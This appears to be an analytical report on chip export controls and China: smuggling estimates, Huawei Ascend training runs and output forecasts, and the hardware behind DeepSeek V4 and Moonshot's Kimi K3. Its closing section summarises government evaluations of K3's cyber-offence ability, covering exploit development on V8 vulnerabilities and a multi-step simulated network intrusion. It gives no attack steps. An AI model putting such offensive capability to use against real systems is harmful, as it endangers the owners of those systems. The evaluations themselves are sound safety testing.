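Estimates of smuggling rely on indirect evidence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with indictments and investigative reporting, then allows for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) look for servers that appear in China's import records but not in other countries' export records. In the table, one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.

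| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, marketplace listings | December 2024 | Stock of about 100,000 H100s, from patchy data |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | Through 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI, trade with Malaysia | 2024 and 2025 | More than $3 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade data | 2026 | At least $11 billion |
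| Nanos and colleagues, own data | Up to December 2026 | Chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The trade figures are also open to doubt, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it sent the server, and the same customs category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues argue that the high average price, $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, shows that many were AI servers. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, but these numbers come from public statistics. At $70,000 per Blackwell chip, the price Unemployment Labs uses, $11 billion would buy almost 160,000 chips. If that is roughly right, smuggling did not slow in 2026.

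Epoch AI's median would make smuggled chips about a third of all Chinese compute. The share is very uncertain. The documented cases equal roughly a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which puts those two sources at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If smugglers brought in *s* million more, their share is

s / (1.2 + s)

or 19 per cent at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57 per cent at the high end. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger Chinese total of about 2.7 million, which includes Western cloud services, and the median would be a quarter of that. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies need, came to 2.8 million, but its author admits to a good deal of guesswork.

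A single training run needs only a small fraction of the smuggled compute. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000. Each Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the best estimate equals 5,000 to 6,250 H100s, or about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. Even if enforcement had stopped nine out of ten smuggled chips, the rest could have trained V4-Pro many times over, provided that one company could gather enough of them. A company needs far more chips to run experiments and serve users, and even partial enforcement affects that work.

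For years Nvidia denied that its chips were being smuggled into China. It called the December 2025 report about DeepSeek "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*), and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say he was certain that nobody was diverting its chips there (CBS News, 2026, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). On 1 December 2026 Huang admitted to House investigators that some chips had ended up in China, but said that Nvidia had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The admission carries more weight than the earlier denials because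 it goes against Nvidia's interests, but it doesn't establish how many chips were smuggled or whether DeepSeek got any of them.

### What V4 would show under each account

If DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, the export controls were not fully enforced, and the model's lag of about eight months tells us little about what a tight ban could achieve. McGuire takes this view and expects that closing the loopholes would give the United States a lead of years instead of months. V4 needed few chips, so that forecast seems optimistic, at least for runs of this size. If DeepSeek instead rented Blackwells abroad, better policing of smugglers would not have stopped it.

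If DeepSeek used H800s, V4 shows how long a stockpile can last. Nvidia had to stop selling the chip to China in October 2023, and two and a half years later the stockpile would still have supported a run three times the size of V3's. This would count against Belfield's argument that companies without new chips soon drop out of the competition. But the stockpile would not last indefinitely, since another threefold increase would take 10,000 H800s more than three months. The traces in V4's weights make it less likely than it seemed in April that DeepSeek used H800s.

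Training on Ascend would show substitution, meaning that China had replaced the goods the supplier club withholds. Stopping every smuggled Nvidia chip would then make little difference, and the club would have to depend on its controls over chipmaking tools and memory. This account has the least support for V4 as a whole. It may describe DeepSeek's future better, since Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

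V4's benchmark scores don't reveal which chips trained it. Without reliable evidence about the hardware, a supplier club can't use those scores to decide whether to pursue smugglers, wait for old chips to become inadequate or tighten its controls on chipmaking.

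## Models trained on Huawei chips

Developers have trained several models entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The best documented are Huawei's own. They show that China can train large models without Nvidia, though this takes more chips and much more engineering. Making enough chips is the harder problem, because Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does.

### Training from scratch

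In January 2024, the speech-technology company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). iFlytek's reasoning model Spark X1 followed a year later. But more than 90 per cent of the 130 Chinese language models in the paper's data for 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips.

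Huawei has published far more about its Pangu models. The Pangu Team's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, which Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends. The formula used above for V3 gives

6 × (135 × 10⁹) × (13.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about three times the figure for V3 and slightly more than the figure for V4-Pro, which came out a year later. Engineers judge the efficiency of such a run by its model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic:

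MFU = useful operations per second / (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

Huawei reports an MFU of over 52 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent for V3. If the chips were Ascend 910Bs, which peak at 376 trillion operations a second, the run took about 11 weeks. At V3's MFU, 3,700 H800s could have done the same work in that time.

In Huawei's tests, Pangu Ultra slightly outscored DeepSeek's R1, released less than three months earlier, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (80.8 per cent to 79.8) and on graduate-level science (74.2 to 71.5). If the results are right, Pangu Ultra was about four to seven months behind the American frontier in April 2025. But Huawei ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in good scores, because it offered the model to customers. The base model's scores are also strangely uneven. It scored 97 per cent on RACE-High, a school reading test,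 where the base model of DeepSeek's V3 scored 51, but 61 per cent on DROP, another reading test, where V3's base model scored 89. Training data that resembled some of the tests could produce such a pattern.

A month later Huawei presented a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. According to the Pangu Team's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), it performed comparably to R1, and Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Better scheduling and communication raised the share of the chips' peak computing power used in training (MFU) from 18.9 to 30.0 per cent. The model is only slightly larger than DeepSeek's V3 and also uses eight of 256 routed experts for each token, so the two training runs are easy to compare. Huawei's 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens a second, while DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed about 3.16 million, more than six times as many per chip. At that rate,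 Huawei's cluster would have needed 117 days to process the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek's processed in 54. V3's use of 8-bit arithmetic explains part of the difference.

None of these models has raised China's best score on Epoch's index by a point or more since January 2025, though Epoch may not have scored them. The case for Z.ai is weaker because Unemployment Labs linked one of its recent models to Hopper chips, so Z.ai probably did not train that model on Ascends from the start.

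All of Huawei's disclosed training runs used several thousand chips, according to Blablová and Rahman, while the largest frontier clusters have hundreds of thousands. The Pangu models therefore show that Ascends could train a model of early 2025, but they provide little evidence about runs ten or a hundred times larger.

### Post-training V4 on Ascends

Post-training is an easier test for a chip, because the developer starts from a finished model and adjusts it with far less data. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describes adjusting all the parameters of both V4 models on Ascend 910Cs to make them better at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and similar planning problems. V4-Pro's average score on four tests in this field rose from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent. V4-Flash's rose from 60.5 to 71.8 per cent, four points above GPT-5.4-Mini's. These gains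 are in one speciality, and the models' general ability came from DeepSeek's original training.

With an open-source training recipe, Huawei's 910C chips used only 11.67 per cent of their peak computing speed to train V4-Pro, a measure known as MFU. The institute's engineers raised this to 34.22 per cent by changing how they divided the model among the chips and rewriting the slowest programs. Each chip's useful speed rose from about 88 trillion to 257 trillion operations a second, out of a peak of 752 trillion. DeepSeek got about 435 trillion from each H800 when it trained V3. The two models make different demands on a chip, but the comparison suggests that a well-tuned 910C reaches about 60 per cent of the useful speed of an H800.

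### DeepSeek's failed run in 2025

After R1's release, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek tried to train R2, R1's planned successor, on the Ascends, but persistent technical problems kept it from completing a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) says these problems delayed the model's release. DeepSeek's next model with a new architecture was V4, in April 2026.

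Huawei had trained a model of similar size only months before DeepSeek failed, but it had designed that model for its Ascend chip. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 designs before choosing one. They made the dimensions of the model's tables multiples of 256, because an Ascend multiplies numbers in blocks of 16 by 16 and wastes capacity on blocks it cannot fill. DeepSeek had spent years adapting its methods to Nvidia's chips and written some instructions in a lower-level language than CUDA, Nvidia's standard software for programming them. Very little of that work carries over to an Ascend. CSIS reports that DeepSeek had judged Huawei's hardware and software to be years away from being a viable alternative.

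### Why training on Ascends is hard

Each Ascend chip is slower than Nvidia's best chips. The table uses Blablová and Rahman's figures, except for the Ascend 950DT, whose figures come from Epoch AI. The B200 is a Blackwell chip.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2026 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Peak speed (H100 = 1) | 0.76 | about 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 |
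| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 144 | 80 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 4 | 3.3 | 8 |

Actual performance is lower. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance. Some published comparisons rate Huawei's chips higher. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR, a sister chip of the 950DT, between the H100 and the stronger H200. The difference probably comes from the number format. The 950 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 and H200 do not support directly, and at that precision it is about as fast as an H100 is with 8-bit numbers. Developers train mostly with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so Epoch's lower figure is the better guide to training performance.

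Slower chips also make a cluster less efficient, because a developer has to divide the work among more of them. Huawei cut Pangu Ultra's layers into eight stages on different chips, which pass small batches of data along like an assembly line. Chips stand idle while the line fills and empties. With *p* stages and *n* batches in each training step, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

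Huawei split the model into eight stages and sent 16 batches through each line of chips per step. With one thick slice of the model on each chip, the chips would have been idle for 30 per cent (7/23) of the time. Using twice as many chips on the same total amount of data per step would have left each line with only eight batches and raised the idle share to 47 per cent. Huawei cut the idle share from 30 to 6.8 per cent by giving each chip six thin slices instead, which let later chips start sooner but required more communication between chips.

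Communication between Ascend servers is slow. In the Pangu Ultra cluster, each link between servers carried 25 gigabytes a second, half as much as in DeepSeek's H800 cluster. For Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei sent tokens between servers in bulk and then distributed them to the experts over the faster links inside each server. Its newer CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of its 910C chips on one fast network. Traffic between V4-Pro's experts accounted for only 14.5 per cent of the communication time on that system, but communication of all kinds took up 52 per cent of the chips' running time before the institute improved its set-up.

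Memory was another constraint, since each chip in the Pangu Ultra cluster had only 64 gigabytes. Besides the parameters, a chip has to keep intermediate results until it has used them to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei discarded some of these results and recalculated them later, and temporarily moved others into the servers' ordinary memory.

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, appeared in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. Developers often complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation, and Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them adapt their programs. The Shenzhen institute's work shows how immature software wastes computing time. V4 uses sparse attention, which consults only selected parts of the earlier text. On Ascend chips, this took about a quarter of the calculation time, but the arithmetic units doing it were busy for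 less than 10 per cent of that time and spent the rest waiting for data. Better software can recover much of this loss, as the threefold gain in MFU suggests, but engineers must redo part of the work for each new model design.

One faulty chip can also halt a long training run until engineers replace it and reload the last saved copy of the model. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 would have four or five failures a day. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some Western analysts considered Ascend chips prone to stability problems, which would make these interruptions more frequent. A run can also fail numerically, when the model's errors suddenly jump and cause lasting damage. Huawei added layers to Pangu Ultra to keep its numbers in range, and reports that no such jump occurred.

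### Chips, dies and memory

Much of Huawei's output so far has depended on foreign parts. An AI chip combines high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. A 910C has two dies of the type used in the 910B. Huawei used shell companies to obtain such dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Officials told CSIS that Huawei got more than 2 million, while RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the number at about 3 million, with the computing power of roughly a million H100s. Huawei also stockpiled South Korean HBM before the American ban of December 2024, news of which had leaked to the press four months earlier. A teardown of a 910C found both TSMC dies and Korean memory. Models trained on such chips therefore show what Huawei can design, but not that China can do without the supplier club's factories.

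As the stockpiles run out, Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. SMIC has no EUV machines and makes chips at the 7-nanometre level with older equipment. According to CSIS's sources, about 80 of the 910B's dies fit on one wafer, and only about 20 per cent of them, or 16, work fully. The share of good dies falls steeply with their size. In a simple model it is

share of good dies = e^(−D × A)

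where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. A 20 per cent yield on the 910B's 6.7 square centimetres implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The 950's dies measure only about 4 square centimetres. At the same defect rate 38 per cent of them would work, and a wafer would yield about 50 good dies instead of 16.

This probably explains why the 950 is weaker than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire reads the decline as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips at scale, and that TSMC had made most of the earlier ones. Epoch AI also attributes the smaller dies to SMIC's yields. But on the figures above, the change roughly doubles the compute Huawei gets from each wafer, so it was a sensible response to the constraint.

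SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres or better would grow from 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected Ascends to need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month, so it thought SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck. Even at 16 good dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would yield 1.4 million working 910Cs a year if packaging ruins a quarter of them, as CSIS's sources say.

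HBM limits production more tightly. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI builds its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from each source of memory:

- 750,000 chips are 950PRs, which probably use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory and suit the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's text.
- 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.
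- 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, equal on paper to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of the compute of Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips, which equal 23 million H100s. Only half of Huawei's chips have the fast memory that large training runs need. By the ratios in the table above, that half equals about 490,000 H100s, and chips with Chinese HBM provide only a quarter of that compute.

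### Competing forecasts of Huawei's output

Estimates of AI chip production in 2025 have differed by a factor of four. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, describes Huawei's plans for the 910C based on unnamed sources. In December McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, published one forecast in line with the highest public estimates and another twice as high. The table converts the 2026 figures into H100-equivalents, using the paper speeds above except in Epoch's row.

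| Forecast | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf News | About 300,000 | 600,000 | 460,000 | Huawei's plan, 910C only |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 630,000 | In 2026, half 910C and half 950 |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million | 1.3 million | Twice the median in both years |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Limited by each source of memory |

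McGuire called the high case very aggressive, but its figure for 2025 matches Epoch's later estimate. Most forecasters apparently underestimated Huawei, perhaps because they did not know the size of its stockpiles. The underestimate hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia. Even in the high case, Huawei's compute falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is increasing both the number and the speed of its chips.

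Epoch AI is similarly pessimistic about the following years. It expects Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to be 11 times the Chinese-made supply in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will by then get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei, so with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made, it would reach about 11 per cent. These forecasts depend heavily on how fast CXMT expands and on SMIC still having no EUV machines.

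Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has. In April 2026, days after V4's release, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders for the Ascend 950, according to Reuters' sources cited in Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on the chip, which gave buyers some assurance that a leading model would work on it.

By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, offers about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the $70,000 that Unemployment Labs assumes for a Blackwell chip, the B300 would still offer 3.6 times as much. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap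 forward again*, reports that Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up.

### Whether the controls hastened self-sufficiency

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. In 2025 he said China was "right behind us". Nvidia had an interest in this argument because it stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, but the argument is plausible. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, so Huawei had few demanding customers to expose the faults in its software. A ban gives Huawei customers, revenue and engineers who have to make its Ascend chips work.

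The market has moved as Huang predicted. In May 2025 he put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50 per cent, down from about 90 per cent before the controls. In June 2026, Deng wrote in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate the country's AI server market. DeepSeek's work on running V4 on Ascends gives Huawei the kind of software help it lacked when Nvidia's chips were plentiful.

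However, Beijing wanted its own chips well before the chip ban of October 2022. Its 2017 plan for AI named hardware as a weakness. Under what CSIS calls the 3-5-2 policy, the Communist Party ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. Huawei planned to have TSMC produce a 7-nanometre AI chip in 2020, and SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by July 2021. But Washington had already restricted Huawei before 2022, and those restrictions may have motivated the company. The 2017 plan is the clearest sign that Beijing's push for its own chips did not begin as a reaction to the ban.

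Beijing's behaviour since then also suggests that it wants more than substitutes for the chips America bans. In December 2025 McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing Nvidia's H20 as a bargaining tactic to get access to better chips. Washington then allowed the much stronger H200, and Beijing limited purchases of that too. It seems willing to accept a shortage to protect the market for domestic chips. Huang's side could answer that Beijing learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on Nvidia, and that a late offer of H200s could not change that.

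The stronger objection is that US controls also limit Huawei's supply. The ban on finished chips sends Huawei customers, but the restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory limit how many chips it can deliver to them. According to CSIS, ASML was about to ship EUV machines to China in early 2020, and SMIC planned to develop a manufacturing process around them. With those machines, SMIC could probably make denser chips today. CSIS also found that a lack of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection held back SMIC's 7-nanometre production and its yields. Bloomberg Economics, as quoted by IEEE ComSoc, took Huawei's plan to double its output as a sign of real progress in working around the controls, but also of continued dependence on 7-nanometre production and stockpiled foreign memory.

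So far, the limits on supply have mattered more. When Huawei cannot fill its orders, extra demand mainly raises prices. Higher prices also help pay for new factories and better software, so the chip ban may speed up Chinese production later even though it leaves Chinese developers short of compute now. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with vertically stacked layers of circuits in 2030, and China's own advanced lithography machines only after that. Stacking is Huawei's main hope of getting around its manufacturing limits. If the controls have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency, most of the benefit to China would come in the 2030s.

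## Kimi K3: Nvidia chips reached through a cloud provider and Southeast Asia

Because Huawei cannot fill its orders, Chinese developers still seek Nvidia chips for their largest training runs. Moonshot AI appears to have obtained enough of them for Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. The model is about five months behind the American frontier on Epoch's index. Most of the public information about those chips comes from unnamed sources and a White House official, whose accounts only partly overlap.

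### The model and its design

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model at its release. A router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). The model uses about 104 billion parameters per token, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot published the weights in late July.

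The company says K3's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of K2, its predecessor from July 2025. In other words, a given amount of training compute now improves the model as much as 2.5 times that amount did before. Such a saving makes up for a 2.5-fold shortage of compute. If frontier compute doubles every six months, a shortage of that size would otherwise cost

6 × log₂(2.5) ≈ 8 months

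of lag. But K3 gains on its rivals only if they become more efficient more slowly. By the standard of Amodei's guess that costs fall about fourfold a year, a 2.5-fold gain in one year is unremarkable, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The 2.5 is also Moonshot's own number, and the company plans to sell shares in Hong Kong early in 2027.

Moonshot attributes the gain to sparser use of experts, better data and training methods, and two changes to the architecture. The first is Kimi Delta Attention. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so twice as much text means four times as much work, and the stored data about earlier tokens keep growing. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a memory of fixed size instead, a table of numbers W. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for updating it, which in simplified notation is

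W_new = W·D + β (v − W·D·k) kᵀ

where k is the token's key (a kind of label), v is the value to store under that label, D holds the rates of forgetting and β sets the strength of the correction. For each token, the model takes three steps:

1. It fades the old memory, which gives W·D.
2. It looks up what the faded memory returns for the key k, and subtracts that from v to find the error.
3. It adds the error, multiplied by β, to the memory under the same key.

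An earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, faded the whole memory at one rate. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate rate for each part of the key, so it can keep some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly. Because a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text, K3 keeps full attention in every fourth attention layer. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) reports that in an experimental Moonshot model from 2025, the method cut memory use by up to 75 per cent and produced output up to six times faster on texts of a million tokens. The 75 per cent cut is about what one would expect if only a quarter of the layers store data that grow with the text.

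The second change, Attention Residuals, alters how layers pass information on. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total with equal weight. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, the total grows with depth, so each layer's share shrinks. With Attention Residuals, each layer learns how much weight to give the outputs of earlier layers. K3 groups the layers into blocks and weights the blocks, which takes less memory. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design matched a standard one while using 20 per cent less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain (1/0.8). If that result carried over to K3 and the gains multiply, the other changes together would have to supply another factor of two.

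### Why commentators declared the American lead gone

K3 debuted in first place for front-end coding, the visible part of websites, on Arena, where users choose the better of two models' outputs. It ranked above Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported that K3 also finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking and cost 40 per cent less. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored 57, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) but well ahead of GLM-5.2 (51), the next open-weight model. Companies would also be able to download K3 and run it themselves, which they cannot do with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

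The day after K3's release, TSMC's shares fell 7 per cent and SoftBank's fell 9 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). A sell-off in chip shares had already begun, so K3 was not the only cause. Shares in Moonshot's Chinese competitor Z.ai fell almost 30 per cent, far more than those of any American company Fortune mentions.

Moonshot's own claims were more modest than the headlines. The company wrote in its launch post that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with "a noticeable gap in user experience". In its table of eight coding benchmarks, K3 beats Fable 5 on three and GPT-5.6 Sol on six. The comparison with Fable 5 gives K3 an advantage, because requests that Fable 5 refused on policy grounds went to the weaker Opus 4.8.

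The price advantage was also smaller in practice. Bank of America's analysts put K3's price at half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but completing Artificial Analysis' tests cost $0.95 per task with K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably because K3 used almost twice as many tokens for the same work. The extra tokens matter more to a company short of chips than to its customers, since each one takes up chip time.

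### What is known about the chips

Moonshot has not said what hardware it used to build K3, and it is a partner of Huawei, according to Fortune (2026). The launch post lists the H200 among the chips on which Moonshot tested how well K3 writes GPU programs. The company therefore had access to some H200s by July, though the post doesn't give their number or location.

Moonshot's largest reported source of Nvidia chips is Alibaba, one of its biggest investors, which expects the companies it backs to use its cloud. The Next Web, summarising a Bloomberg report, says Alibaba supplied the cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips on which Moonshot trained K3. Several unnamed people said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied providing H200s but did not deny supplying the cluster, and it would not say which chips it had provided.

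A rough calculation shows what such a cluster could do. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, 33 trillion, training took

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The H200 calculates as fast as the H800 and has more memory. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, 20,000 H200s would finish the run in about four weeks. 20,000 H20s, each with about 15 per cent of the H200's peak speed, would take six months. So if Alibaba's denial is true, the run more likely used H100s or H800s than H20s.

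Alibaba had reasons to deny supplying the H200s whether or not it had done so. The first licensed H200s reached Chinese companies in August, a month after K3's release, so if the 20,000 chips were in China before then, they could hardly have been licensed imports. If they were abroad, renting them was generally lawful. The Next Web says their location is unclear and that Chinese clouds have sometimes leased foreign-owned chips overseas and provided the capacity to customers in China. The cluster is close in size to Megaspeed's H200 order for Alibaba, though that may be a coincidence.

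The claims about Blackwell chips began with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. On 22 July he wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). He presented both as violations of export rules. Acquiring the servers clearly was one, but using the chips in Thailand may not have been, because Chinese companies could generally still rent chips there. Because he wrote "likely", it is also uncertain whether the chips trained K3. Kratsios made the accusation six days after K3 had embarrassed American developers, and in the same post he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude.

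A person familiar with Moonshot then told Bloomberg that the company had a way to access Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether Moonshot rented or bought them. This supports what Kratsios said about the region but does not settle the legal question.

Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, which draws on the same report, two Chinese companies had Blackwells in their own data centres, but neither had enough for the run, so Moonshot worked out how to connect eight-chip servers across data centres. These were probably not the GB300s Kratsios described, which normally come in racks of 72 chips. Connecting distant servers slows training, so a company with enough chips in one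 place would have little reason to do it.

| Claim | Basis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba supplied 20,000 Nvidia chips | Bloomberg report; Alibaba did not deny it | Where the chips were |
| They were H200s | Several unnamed people; Alibaba denies it | Which chips they were instead |
| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers and used GB300s in Thailand | Kratsios | Whether they trained K3 |
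| Moonshot has a Southeast Asian channel for Blackwells | One unnamed person | Rental or purchase |
| Blackwells did part of K3's training | Three unnamed people | How many chips, and for which stage |

These accounts can all be true, because Moonshot could have used Alibaba's Hoppers for most of the training and Blackwells for the rest, or for experiments. A BIS spokesperson told The Information that the agency was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. Another official said talks about blacklisting Moonshot were preliminary.

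If the Hopper cluster was enough, the ban on Blackwells did little to prevent K3. Any company backed by a large cloud provider could manage a four-week run on 20,000 H200s, which the US government was willing to license. If Moonshot could not have trained K3 without Blackwells, enforcement matters more, and the effort of joining servers across data centres suggests that chip scarcity already slowed the company.

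Bloomberg later saw documents describing a deal for Blackwell chips inside China. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents don't show how that company got them. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

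The deal came too late for K3 and was small, at 256 chips if each server held the usual eight. Bloomberg put the price at about four and a half times the American rate. If the documents are genuine, a buyer in China could get the newest chips, but far fewer for the same money than an American buyer would.

Moonshot's shortage was most visible in inference. Within days of the launch, it suspended new subscriptions because demand had strained its computing capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot serves its users mainly with H20s. At 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights alone take about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 17 H100s, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips. Releasing the weights eased the shortage because other companies could serve K3 on their own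 hardware.

### The joint British and American cyber test

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published results from two tests of K3's ability to attack computer systems.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a known vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it completes. Early stages include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and later ones include reading and writing the program's memory. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

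The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, each building on earlier ones, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 made ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
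| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, and clearly worse than the best American models. The counts of complete attacks are imprecise because each model had only ten attempts. If two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as one complete attack against six would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The code execution result is much harder to explain by chance.

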